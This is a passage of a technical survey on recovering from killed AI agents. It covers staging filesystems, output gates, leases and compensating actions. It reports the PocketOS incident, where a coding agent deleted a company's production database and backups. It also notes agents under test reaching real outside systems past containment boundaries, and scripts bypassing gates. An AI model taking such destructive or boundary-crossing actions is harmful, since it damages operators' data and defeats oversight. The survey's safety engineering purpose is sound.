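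*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud machines and smaller devices, reports a small test of five-second leases on network routes. With renewals every two seconds, the routes were available in all 240 checks. Renewing 1,000 routes that often would take 500 renewals a second. Without renewals, the routes disappeared between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds after registration. The test checked only whether the system still listed a route, so it shows that expiry stops new callers from finding a service but not that it ends work in progress.

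Leases can also apply to permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits how long an agent can hold extra permissions, with a maximum of 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The issuer withdraws each permission when it expires, so the scheme doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But a script that keeps running after its agent stops could still write for up to 20 minutes, and the migration script needed only a few minutes for its whole job, including 1,000 emails. The design also allows earlier revocation, provided that services check the permission while the code is using it.

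A lease may lapse while people still want the work to continue, because the harness restarts slowly, loses its connection or waits overnight for someone's approval. An agent can request a new permission if the old one expires, but if a server's lease expires, the company may lose 19 hours of a 20-hour computation. Leases limit how long orphaned work can continue, but an expired server lease is still a hard kill at an unplanned moment, and it could stop the migration script between the two servers.

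### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have killed agents with a shell at random moments and scored the state they left behind. The main part of *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* does similar scoring, but for code that failed during a run. Trofimov and Novikov searched recorded AppWorld runs for blocks of code that had failed after attempting at least one change. They replayed a sample of 200 and compared the databases before the block, after it and at the end of the run. This confirmed that 145 blocks had made part of their changes. In 30 of the 143 with a clear outcome, the agent's recovery did further harm that was still there at the end of the run, such as repeating an order or emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the estimated rate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

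In the study, a harness ledger that recognised repeated calls by their content would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, after an agent clears a cart, it may need to add the same product again.

Ordinary errors in the agents' code caused these interruptions, and almost all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app. The agent was still running, with its plan and the error message in its context. After a hard kill, a replacement agent would have neither unless the harness had saved them, so the rate of harmful recoveries could be higher, although a good ledger might lower it.

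Other studies either kill processes without giving the agent a shell or test a coding agent without killing it. Xu killed processes, but only around wrapped database operations. *Callability Is Not Operability* also injects its faults at the tool boundary. It judges each run by the lasting state of the system behind the tools and ignores the agent's own account. The missing experiment could use the same method. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes the agent's workspace at nine points in each of 120 coding scenarios and checks the final state, but it leaves the agent running.

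*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) reports a test that killed an agent's worker process with a single SIGKILL. A new worker completed the task once, and the system rejected a reply that carried the dead worker's identifier. The kill came while the system was waiting for a reply, and the paper states that the test does not cover a crash during an external side effect.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams test their own systems in a similar way. They would stop the agent's process after several steps, without deleting anything, and check whether a replacement can identify from the saved records which work is complete, pending or uncertain. The paper also recommends killing the process just after an external effect succeeds but before the harness records it. The replacement passes if it returns a recorded result, reaches the same external state, or stops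 and reports that the state is unknown.

Kills at chosen moments like these test for failures that an engineer already expects. Random kills would also interrupt scripts that nobody had examined, in proportion to the time agents spend running them. The experiment would have to kill only the harness in some runs and the whole container in others. It would also have to wait before scoring the result, because a surviving process or a rented server can keep changing things after the agent has stopped.

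## Can changes on the machine be held back until someone accepts them?

An operating system can hold back nearly every file change made by any program an agent runs, with little overhead. If the agent is killed before anyone accepts the changes, the real files are untouched. The protection is weaker while the system applies accepted changes, and holding changes back doesn't show whether they make sense as a whole.

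### Copy-on-write staging

The usual technique is copy-on-write. For the agent that renames a function in 300 files with one line of shell, it works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the operator lays a staging filesystem over the real one and runs the agent's commands so that they can reach files only through it.
2. When a command reads an unchanged file, the staging filesystem returns the real contents.
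3. When a command first changes a file, the staging filesystem copies it to a private layer and changes the copy. From then on, the agent reads the copy.
4. When a command deletes a file, the staging filesystem records the deletion in the layer. The file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk.
5. After a kill, the operator either discards the layer or keeps it for review.

YoloFS's *Design and implementation* notes that file operations look normal to the agent. In a demonstration of this by the database company Turso, using its tool AgentFS, a coding agent deletes the project's README and reports that it is gone, while Git finds no change in the real folder. But AgentFS labels only the project folder as copy-on-write. Several of the user's other folders, including the one with the agent's own settings, are writable without that label.

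Staging captures file changes that wrapped tools miss when the agent uses a shell, because a Python script and an editing tool write to the same layer. It covers only processes that run on top of the staging filesystem. If the agent sends a command to a database server that the user started earlier, the server writes to the real disk. A script that keeps running after a kill can also change the layer during review, so the operator has to end the agent's processes first.

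A sandbox alone doesn't hold changes back until someone accepts them. If it allows writes to the project folder, a process killed halfway through the renaming still leaves the project half-renamed. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing, including transactions. They note that a sandbox confines the agent as a whole and adds no protection inside. A disposable container comes closer to holding changes back if the operator copies the project in and copies the results out only when the work is finished.

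### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS as part of the Linux kernel. It covers the whole filesystem, not only the project folder, and keeps staged changes in three parts:

- The file store holds a numbered copy of every file that the agent has created or changed.
- The override tree, kept in memory, links each changed path to a numbered copy, to another place in the real filesystem, or to nothing if the agent deleted the file.
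- The session journal, a file on disk, records every change to the tree.

Because the tree stores paths separately from contents, renaming a large file changes one entry and copies no data.

After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent changes one of those files again, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. If the agent finds a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned work stays in the journal, where the user can review it and the agent can go back to it.

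At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit them because the kernel rejects commit requests from processes that run inside the agent's view of the filesystem. Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can also ask the user before a program opens a sensitive file.

The journal and the copies survive a crash. When the user next mounts YoloFS, its command-line program replays the journal and rebuilds the tree. The journal records which copy belongs to which path, but not the individual writes. If the kill happens while a program is writing a file, the rebuilt view contains a partly written file, and the journal doesn't mark it as incomplete. The user can still go back to the snapshot taken before that command.

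Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tiny projects, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. One formatting script deleted the documentation. Claude Code received no hint to look for damage. In 8 of the 11 tasks, it noticed the problem in the list of changes and restored the previous snapshot by itself. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other one.

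This is good evidence that an agent corrects more mistakes when it can see what its commands did. It is weaker evidence about users, because nobody reviewed the three remaining cases. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing folder was easier to notice than it would be in a large project.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex did about as well as Claude Code with YoloFS, succeeding in 100% of tasks and needing the user 0.4 times per task. Reading and writing a large staged file ran within 2% of the normal speed. None of these tests involved killing an agent.

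### BranchFS and the branch() call

Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets a branch, which is a private layer over a shared parent. The parent is read-only while it has branches. When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's changes to the parent and invalidates the parent's other branches, whose next file operation returns an error. A branch can have branches of its own, and each commits only to its immediate parent, so the real files change only when a top-level branch commits.

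Creating a branch took 292 to 317 microseconds, with no clear dependence on whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS only has to create an empty layer. The time to commit or abort depends on how much the agent changed:

| Changed data | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

These are medians of ten trials. Programs call `fsync` to force data onto the disk so that it survives a power failure. To speed up writing, BranchFS accepts this call on a branch but does nothing until the commit. Killing a process before then doesn't lose the data it has already written, because the operating system still holds it, but a power failure can destroy that data.

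BranchFS manages files but not processes. Wang and Zheng's proposed system call for containing an agent's processes, `branch()`, would manage both. Committing a branch would also end the processes in the losing branches. Their paper only described a design, but their slides for the Open Source Summit 2026 report a working prototype, made of three patches to Linux 6.17, that can create, commit and abort branches and kill the processes in the losing ones. In rough checks, creating branches took 61 to 70 microseconds and committing took 12 to 25. The barrier meant to stop branches from interfering with one another's processes doesn't work yet. Wang and Zheng have postponed support for branching memory and for nested branches, and they list a first proposal to the Linux developers as a future step.

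Unlike YoloFS, this design lets a branch accept its own changes. In the published example, the process that tries a fix commits the changes itself if the attempt succeeds. That suits a race between candidate fixes when a reliable test can judge them, but it doesn't protect against an agent that wrongly believes it succeeded.

### Saving running processes as well

YoloFS and BranchFS keep files but not the memory of running programs. Killing a program can still destroy a Python session with a large dataset loaded or a browser session with a half-completed form.

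*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the files and the agent's process. Between the agent's actions, it freezes the current file layer, adds a new one on top, and makes a frozen copy of the process. It also writes the process to disk in the background. To go back, it switches to the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy, or from the disk if that copy is gone.

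Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save a whole virtual machine, and with a simple method that copies the files back and reruns the agent's commands. The agents were searching for software repairs, which involves going back often:

| System | What it saves | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | The task's files and the agent's processes | 11 ms, while the agent waits for the model | 2 ms, or 9 ms from disk |
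| CubeSandbox | A whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | A whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copy and rerun | Files and a list of commands | 313 ms, once at the start | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. On average, one step of the search altered about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox does not save the machine's kernel or files outside the task's repository, so a change that a script makes in a system folder survives a rollback. A snapshot of the whole machine can include system folders and any database server running on the machine.

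The difference in speed matters less for recovering from kills than it appears to from the table. A search saves its state after nearly every action, and with E2B this made runs take 64% to 86% longer than the model and the actions alone would have. An operator who only wants a recovery point could take an E2B snapshot every five minutes, which would take up less than 0.4% of the time.

A newer system, *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also covers changes at outside services. It combines snapshots of files and processes with recorded actions that offset supported remote changes. Its state management added 1% to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks.

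After a rollback, the agent's conversation may describe changes that no longer exist. Planarian also gives the harness a description of the restored state and of what earlier attempts led to, so the agent can learn from a failed attempt without assuming that its effects are still there. DeltaBox, by contrast, resumes the agent's process with no sign that a rollback happened.

An operator needs saved process memory to roll back a running agent, but not to restart after a hard kill. If the operator rolls back only the files while the agent keeps running, its processes may still hold file contents that no longer exist, so their memory has to be restored too. A hard kill ends those processes, so a new agent can start from the files alone and loses only the session. Wang and Zheng note that current coding agents mostly save their progress in files anyway.

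A restored process may also differ from the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that preserve a browser's memory, but restoring them closes its network connections. The paper checks a restore by comparing what is visible before and after, and acknowledges that a match does not prove the two states are the same. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that saving more of the state does not guarantee a safe recovery, because effects elsewhere persist and some systems restore parts of the state independently.

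### A kill during the commit

With staging, the files are at risk during the commit instead of throughout the agent's run. In a test based on Linux kernel development, YoloFS took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, which is about a thousandth of an hour-long session. Killing the agent doesn't interrupt the commit, because the user's own program carries it out. A power failure could still interrupt it, as could the user closing the terminal too early.

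YoloFS commits one path at a time, installing a staged copy, moving a real file or deleting one. If the commit stops after 170 of the 300 files, the real project is only partly renamed. Zhong and colleagues describe how to recover a staged session but not an interrupted commit.

Running the commit again would not always repair the damage. Installing the same staged copy twice is harmless, but moving files isn't idempotent. Suppose the agent has swapped files a and b. The override tree then links path a to the real file b, and path b to the real file a. If the power fails after the commit has swapped them but before YoloFS clears the journal, a second commit will swap them back. To avoid this, the program would have to record each completed move, much as a harness records payments in a ledger.

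Wang and Zheng call the BranchFS commit atomic, but they describe it as a series of steps. BranchFS first applies the deletions to the parent, then copies the changed files, and finally increases a counter that invalidates the other branches. Only the counter changes in a single step. If BranchFS is killed between the deletions and the copying, the parent could be left without the deleted files or their replacements. Wang and Zheng don't explain how to recover from this in the paper or the slides. The operator can discard the parent if it is itself a branch, but if it is the real folder, the real files are damaged.

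Engineers can close this gap with a manifest like the one *Cordon* writes before a commit and uses for recovery. They can also build a complete new version of the folder beside the old one and then redirect a single link to it. Linux can replace a link in one step, so if the program is killed, the link still points to one complete version or the other. DeltaBox applies the same principle to its checkpoints and makes each one available only in the last step, so nobody can restore a half-finished one. The link works only for changes within one folder, so if the agent has also edited settings elsewhere, the commit needs something like *Cordon*'s manifest. The tests of *Cordon*, YoloFS and BranchFS don't include an interrupted commit, so how well any of the three recovers from one is unknown.

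### Intact files, unfinished work

Suppose the kill comes earlier, when the shell command has renamed the function in only 170 of the 300 files. Every file in the staged layer opens normally, and the journal matches the copies. But the program no longer works, because the other 130 files still use the old name.

Discarding the whole layer is safe, but it throws away anything useful the agent did earlier in the session. With YoloFS, the user can instead return to the snapshot before the command. That works here because a single command did all the renaming. If the agent had edited the files one at a time and taken a snapshot after each edit, there would be 300 snapshots, and only the last would contain the finished renaming. A background script creates a similar problem, because the next snapshot may be taken before the script finishes.

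Testing the program can often identify the useful snapshots, which a filesystem can't do. Dong and colleagues save a checkpoint before each test and restore it afterward to remove the test's temporary files. They store the result with the corresponding point in the search. A harness could use the same method after a kill to find the latest snapshot that passes. However, tests detect only the faults they cover. If an agent has removed an old password check but not yet added the new one, the program may still pass every test.

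Continuing from the half-finished state can be harder than starting again. If the task was renaming a function, a new agent can find the 130 remaining files by searching for the old name. But suppose the agent was converting a price list from dollars to euros when it crashed. A price of 40 could be in either currency, and running the script on the whole list again would convert some prices twice. Staging lets the operator go back to the original list, but an operator who wants to keep the partial result still has no record of progress.

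### Edits by other people

The longer changes stay staged, the more likely someone else is to change the same files. Suppose the agent copies a settings file to its layer at 10:00, a colleague corrects a tax rate in the real file at 10:20, and the user commits the agent's work at 11:00. If the commit replaces the real file with the agent's copy without checking whether the real file has changed, the correction is lost. Zhong and colleagues describe no such check in YoloFS and leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other systems. Databases often prevent this by recording which version a change started from and rejecting the change if the current version is different. A staging filesystem could do the same for each file.

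That check would miss conflicts between different files. If the colleague adds a new file at 10:20 that uses the old function name, the check finds no conflict because the agent never touched that file. The commit succeeds for all 300 files, and the new file stops working. To catch this, the user would have to rerun the tests on the combined result before committing.

BranchFS avoids most conflicts by making the parent read-only and keeping only one branch's changes. But colleagues can't edit the parent while an agent is working unless they bypass BranchFS and change the underlying folder directly. BranchFS also can't combine changes from two branches, and Wang and Zheng leave merging to future work.

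Restoring a snapshot on a shared machine can also erase other people's work. If the operator restores the whole filesystem to 10:00, the colleague's correction disappears along with the agent's changes. Whole-machine snapshots therefore suit a machine that only the agent uses.

### Changes that nobody reads

The user's review is supposed to catch what the agent missed. YoloFS makes this easier by listing the files that changed, whereas an ordinary approval prompt shows only a command. It also replaces many interruptions with one final decision. This could help with the problem of automatic approval, which was involved in 80 of the 290 public reports of file misuse.

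Even a single decision at the end can cover too many changes to review carefully. At one second per file, a user would need almost 28 hours to check the 100,000 files in the kernel test. Most users would check a few and accept the rest. They could easily miss a deleted source folder, like the one that Claude Code treated as normal.

Software can shorten the list by grouping files that a build can recreate, and can list deletions and changes outside the project first. The user could then concentrate on a few dozen changes. But a YoloFS commit applies to the whole session, so a user who objects to one file has to get that change reversed before accepting the others. Zhong and colleagues did not test how many harmful changes people catch in such a review. An operator can rely on staging to preserve the original files after a kill but, without that evidence, can't rely on the review to keep harmful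 changes out of them.

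## What can be done about effects that leave the machine?

A staging filesystem can discard a half-finished edit, but it can't recall a message that has already been sent. Wang and Zheng state that when a BranchFS branch aborts, the effects its programs had over the network, on other programs or on attached devices remain. Suppose the migration script runs inside a branch and the operator aborts the branch after 420 emails. The files on the agent's machine return to their old contents, but 420 customers still have an email about a change that the company has called off. Wang and Zheng conclude that a complete system would also hold back outgoing actions until the commit and drop them on an abort, but they have not built this part.

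### The output commit problem

Crash-recovery researchers have studied this difficulty since the 1980s. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews systems of communicating programs that save their state from time to time and restart from a saved state after a failure. It treats everything that can't roll back as a single "outside world process". This includes printers, which can't take back a printed character, and cash machines, which can't recover the money they have paid out.

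Suppose a program saves its state at 10:00, tells a cash machine at 10:04 to pay a customer, and crashes at 10:05. It restarts from the 10:00 state, which has no record of the withdrawal, although the customer has the cash. To prevent this, the system must not release any output until it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. Meeting this requirement is called the output commit problem.

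The system can save its state just before each output, but that is slow if outputs are frequent. It can instead log every unpredictable event that reaches the program, such as an incoming message. The program is deterministic between these events, so after a crash the system can replay the log to reach the same state. In the strictest version, the program waits until an event's log entry is safely stored before letting anyone outside see the event's effects. Elnozahy and colleagues note that this makes recovery simple but slows normal running. The system also has to store outside input before using it, because it may not be able to get that input again.

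Each reply from an agent's model is an unpredictable event of this kind. If a harness stores each reply before carrying out its tool call, it can repeat exactly the same request after a crash. This would avoid the altered reference numbers that made restored agents pay twice. Scripts are harder to replay because the system would also have to log every clock reading, random number and other unpredictable event they depend on.

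Replay restores the lost state after a power failure, but it doesn't help an operator who stopped the agent because its plan was bad. Holding the output until someone accepts the state works in both cases.

### Output gating in Speculator

Holding outgoing messages and requests at the environment boundary until someone or something releases them is called output gating. Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, built an early version into the Linux kernel to save time. A program that uses files on another machine often has to wait while the file server confirms that the local copy is current. Their system, Speculator, lets the program continue on the assumption that it is:

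1. The kernel saves a copy of the running process, which takes about 52 microseconds for a small one.
2. The program carries on with the predicted answer.
3. If the program writes to the screen or the network, the kernel puts the output in a queue attached to the saved copy.
4. If the prediction was right, the kernel delivers the queued output and deletes the copy. If it was wrong, the kernel throws the output away, ends the process and starts again from the copy.

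Programs need no changes, because all their output already passes through the kernel. The kernel also tracks guesses across programs. If a program running on a guess writes to a file and a second program reads that file, the second program also depends on the guess, and the kernel rolls both back if the guess fails.

Some operations, such as restarting the computer, can't be queued or reversed. When a program attempts one, Speculator stops it until the server's answer arrives. Nightingale and colleagues began with a version that stopped the program at every system call, which was slow but always correct, and then exempted the calls they could show to be harmless. An engineer building a gate for agents could sensibly do the same, because a forgotten case would then cause a delay rather than an unintended payment.

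With Speculator, a standard network filesystem ran more than twice as fast on a local network and more than 14 times as fast when the round trip took 30 milliseconds. The method suits file servers because their answers are easy to predict and arrive quickly. Speculator makes a new saved copy whenever the last one is more than half a second old. An agent's task may run for hours, and the outcome is much harder to guess than whether a file has changed.

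### Gates for agents

Many companies now run their agents' traffic through a gateway. These products route requests, manage permissions and log activity (Hayes and Downie, 2026, *Agent gateway*, an IBM explainer). A gateway that does only this allows or blocks each request, but doesn't hold it until somebody has accepted the task that produced it. Wang and Zheng regard a gateway as a natural place to add such holding. The outbox in *Cordon* already holds messages for a whole task, but it does so where the harness dispatches tool calls, above the environment boundary.

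*Stop Means Stop* describes SoundGate, which comes closer to a gate at the boundary. It is a separate program that must admit each effect before a tool may carry it out. The motive was a fault in the approval steps of agent frameworks. When a model asked for two actions in one turn and one needed a person's approval, the other went ahead during the pause in all five tested frameworks that have such a step. A person who rejected the plan might therefore find that half of it had already happened. Live models triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

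Each request to SoundGate carries the identifier of the agent's run, a key for the effect and a note of whether it needs approval. The gate applies its rules in a fixed order:

- If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the request.
- If the gate has already released an effect with the same run and key, refuse the request as a duplicate.
- If a person has rejected the effect, refuse it.
- If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
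- Otherwise, release it.

Cancelling a run at the gate also drops everything the gate is holding for it. If the operator does this as well as killing the agent, a script that survives the kill can do no further harm through the gate.

A script could still bypass the gate, as it could any wrapper. To prevent this, *Stop Means Stop* also describes two ways to make the Linux kernel block a tool's network traffic to every address except the gate's, so a script that tries to go around the gate gets an error. Files and channels between programs on the same machine need separate kernel rules. In the paper's tests, the gate blocked every fault found in the frameworks, refused no legitimate change in the customer-service tasks and added about a millisecond per change. Any guarantee enforced at a boundary fails if an agent gets past it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under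 test had reached real outside systems.

A hard kill would still cause trouble in two cases under these rules. First, SoundGate records an effect, such as a payment, as released before the tool performs it. If the kill lands between those steps, the payment never happens, and SoundGate refuses a retry in the same run as a duplicate. Second, the operator may cancel the old run and start a new one. SoundGate keeps each run's keys separate to prevent interference between runs that use the same key, so it won't stop the new run from repeating a payment that the old run made. In both cases the harness has to find out from the payment service what happened, as it would without a gate.

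### Which messages can wait

Gating works better when the agent doesn't need a reply. The agent can finish its work without an answer to a confirmation email or a finished report, so the gate can hold the message until the commit, and a kill before then loses only a draft. The blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, by miclchen, proposes making this the default for every service an agent uses, with emails saved as drafts and chat messages placed in a review queue. The main drawback is delay. An email warning a colleague that a meeting has moved to three o'clock is useless if it isn't sent until the task commits at four.

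A booking can't wait in the same way. Suppose an agent asks an airline to reserve a seat and needs the confirmed arrival time to choose a hotel. If the gate holds the request until the task commits, the airline never receives it and never replies. Without the reply, the agent can't choose the hotel or finish the task, so the task never commits. Speculator avoids this deadlock because it decides whether to release output based on the file server's answer, which doesn't depend on anything in the queue.

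The operator can break the circle in several ways, each with a drawback. The gate can release the booking early, but the seat is then actually reserved, so an abort has to cancel it. The gate can return a guessed reply, as Speculator does, but a wrong guess about an arrival time wastes all the work that follows. Or the harness can commit the task in stages, one for each reply the agent needs. A trip that needs twelve replies then has twelve commits, and a kill between any two of them leaves the trip partly booked.

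Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, lets bookings take effect immediately and cancels them if the transaction aborts. In the main example, three copies of an agent plan the same trip in different ways. Each must make real reservations to learn prices and availability, so hotels and airlines temporarily hold three sets of bookings for a traveller who wants only one trip. Delaying commits can also hold up other work. If an agent hangs in Atomix, later transactions that touch the same resource must wait until the program coordinating the agents abandons that agent.

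Reads raise a different problem because they can disclose data. Suppose a script fails and the agent pastes the error message, which happens to contain a customer's password, into a search engine. The search is harmless for recovery after a kill, because it changed nothing that needs repair and a new agent can safely repeat it. SoundGate does not treat reads as effects for this reason. A gate designed only for crash recovery would therefore allow the search, even though the search company now has the password and no rollback on the agent's machine can remove it from the company's records.

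Holding the search until the commit would stall the agent, just as it did with the booking, so the gate has to allow or block it at once, based on its destination and content. The gate can match a known password, but a summary or an encoded copy may get past it. *Cordon* addresses this by recording which earlier results each new result came from. If an agent reads a log that contains a secret, summarises it and prepares a chat message from the summary, the runtime can trace the message back to the secret before sending it. In 45 test workflows with a risky step, such as a leak, an unsafe file change or a mass deletion, this approach stopped the step in time in all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The same researchers built the system and the workflows, so it may do less well on risks they didn't have in mind.

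A gate also can't assume that every read is safe to repeat. Some websites confirm an order or cancel a subscription when a person opens a link. The same problem came up inside one machine with Speculator, because reading from certain channels between programs removes the data, so it can't be read again.

### What the receiving service has to do

If the connection breaks after a gate has released a request, neither the gate's records nor a harness's ledger can show whether the other side acted on it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, gives the general reason. Some functions need information available only to the programs at the two ends of a connection, so the network between them can't provide those functions completely, though a partial version may be worth having for performance.

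"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses duplicate messages as one example. A network can remove duplicates it created itself. But if the sending program retries after a failure, the two messages look unrelated to the network, and only the receiving program can recognize them as the same request. Receipts have a similar weakness, because they can confirm that a message reached the right computer but not that the program there carried out the request.

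A gate for agents sits in the middle, like the network in these examples. It can prevent many bad requests from leaving, but the service at the other end has to carry part of the guarantee for those that do leave. Some useful features are already common:

| What the service offers | What the operator can do after a kill | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rejection | Send the request again with the same key | The service may have deleted its record of the key |
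| Delayed deletion | Restore the data before the delay ends | The application has no data in the meantime |
| A cancellation window | Withdraw an order or message before the service acts on it | Nobody may notice the mistake in time |
| A database branch | Discard the branch and keep the real data | The real data may have changed while the agent worked |

A delay helps only if it gives people enough time to notice the problem and respond, and if the agent can't cut it short. Many services that move deleted data to a trash folder also offer a command to empty that folder, and a script that needs disk space might well delete the data and then run that command. The service should therefore require a permission for final deletion that the agent's credentials don't include.

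A database branch is a copy that an agent can change without affecting the original, like a BranchFS branch for files. In the migration example, the agent could copy the 1,000 records and test the new table on a branch. If someone kills the agent, the real database is unchanged. A branch also avoids the circular wait, because the database answers the agent's queries immediately from the branch. Replacing the real database with the branch afterward would erase any edits customers made in the meantime. Instead, the operator can run the tested script on the real database, preferably in a single transaction.

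The operator of an agent often cannot control what other companies' services offer. If a service neither rejects duplicate requests nor allows cancellation, the operator can hold each request for a person to check, or accept that after some kills, someone will have to phone the company to find out whether the request went through.

### Why compensation is not undo

If a request has taken effect and the service can't withdraw it, the remaining option is compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in their 1987 paper *Sagas*, to avoid long database transactions that keep other users waiting. Either all the steps T₁ to Tₙ run, or the system stops after some step Tⱼ and runs the compensating steps C in reverse order:

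T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Garcia-Molina and Salem stated that this sequence need not restore the original state. Suppose an airline has sold 60 seats on a flight when an agent books one more, and five other people then book, for a total of 66. Cancelling the agent's booking must bring the total to 65. A true rollback would reset it to 60, erasing the other five bookings.

Other people can also act on what they observe before the compensation. If the agent took the last seat at 10:00 and gave it back at 10:20, a customer who found the flight full at 10:10 may have bought a ticket elsewhere. In that case the airline has lost a sale, even though its records look right again. A gate would have prevented this by holding back the booking, if the agent could have continued without the airline's reply.

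Kang and colleagues score such differences in POLAR, their filter for actions that are hard to reverse. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score of at most 1. One that can only be compensated loses points for what remains, such as a cancellation fee or an entry in an audit record. An irreversible action scores 0, and a series of actions gets the lowest score among them. For example, if the person who sets the scores deducts 0.3 for a fee, the booking scores 0.7, below the 0.8 that the filter required in tests. Kang and colleagues caution that a good score is a hypothesis about recovery and doesn't prove that the reversal will succeed.

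Compensation can fail like any other request. Atomix tries a failed compensation up to three times and then records it for a person to handle. Compensation can also arrive too early. Suppose the operator kills an agent while its booking request is still on the way to the airline. The recovery program asks the airline to cancel the booking, the airline finds none, and then the original request arrives and books the seat. No program on the agent's side can stop the request once it has left, but the airline can refuse it if it has recorded the identifier from the cancellation request.

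A second kill may interrupt the compensation, so each compensating step must be safe to repeat. Cancelling a particular reservation is usually safe to repeat, but a refund needs its own idempotency key, or the company may pay it twice.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 showed how much can depend on the service that receives an agent's request. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and the backups of its storage volume. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to Railway did this, and a 30-hour outage followed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire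 database gets their data* reported that Railway first indicated that it couldn't restore the data, but later did.

Nobody could realistically have killed the agent within nine seconds, and killing it after the request had reached Railway would have changed nothing. Staging on the agent's machine would not have helped, because the database was elsewhere. A ledger would have recorded the deletion without reversing it. A gate could have prevented the loss by holding the request for approval, but only if its rules classified the request as a deletion. A narrower credential could also have prevented it. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one customer called the scope of Railway's access tokens dangerous, and another asked for keys with limited permissions.

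After the deletion, recovery depended on Railway, which could have delayed the deletion or kept the backups where the same request couldn't remove them. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since extended its existing policy of a 48-hour delay on deletions. According to a reply in the thread sungkhum started, which also mentions a two-day grace period, Railway had grace periods for deleting volumes before the incident. So the safeguard seems to have existed but not to have covered the route the agent took.

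With the delay in place, a customer in the same position would still lose access to the data at first, but could restore it if somebody noticed within 48 hours. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday, so the delay would have ended on Sunday. Crane was writing about the loss by the day after the deletion, but a company that discovered it on Monday morning would have been too late to restore the data.

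## What the dispute means for open-ended tasks

In an open-ended task, nobody can list the steps, effects or end point before the work starts. A payment, a database migration and a holiday booking all have an end, so they are not open-ended. An open-ended task may be a week spent by a coding agent making a company's web application load faster. It may also be running a small online ceramics shop, where an agent answers customers, reorders stock, buys advertising and issues refunds for as long as the shop exists. Agents are moving towards longer work of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that the coding agent Claude Code was working on its own for longer.

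### Where the three views come under strain

Wrapped tools and restricted interpreters both depend on somebody knowing in advance what the agent will need. On Wednesday, the coding agent may discover that the slowest page depends on a setting at an image-hosting company, and that nobody has written a tool to change that setting. The agent can either wait for an engineer to write one or change the setting through a shell or browser, without a wrapped tool's protection.

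Plans for undoing work have the same weakness. The saga that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed works only if someone can write the long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones. Kang and colleagues' SagaLLM prepares its compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, but an open-ended task has no complete workflow at that point. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a way to build the list of compensating actions as the work proceeds. Each completed step returns the name and details of the action that would reverse it, and the system adds these to a log. If no program can reverse the step, the logged action may just be to send a person a request for help. This suits open-ended work, but only for steps whose tools return a reversing action, which a shell command does not.

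Staging in the environment doesn't need a list of tools, but it works poorly for long tasks. Gray complained that designers assumed transactions would last minutes rather than weeks. Databases often lock whatever a transaction is using, and he reported that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for one another forever, rise with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would produce sixteen times as many. He proposed that a long transaction hold locks only while it is making changes, although this would let others see unfinished work. A staging filesystem avoids locks by working on a copy, but by Friday the coding agent's copy is still based on Monday's code, which its colleagues have changed every day since.

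Most of the shop's steps need a live reply, so a gate that holds outgoing messages would have to release nearly all of them as soon as they arrived.

Neither task has a natural moment to commit, because an application can always load a little faster and a successful shop keeps running. Candea and Fox avoided these difficulties by limiting crash-only design to short tasks inside one organisation.

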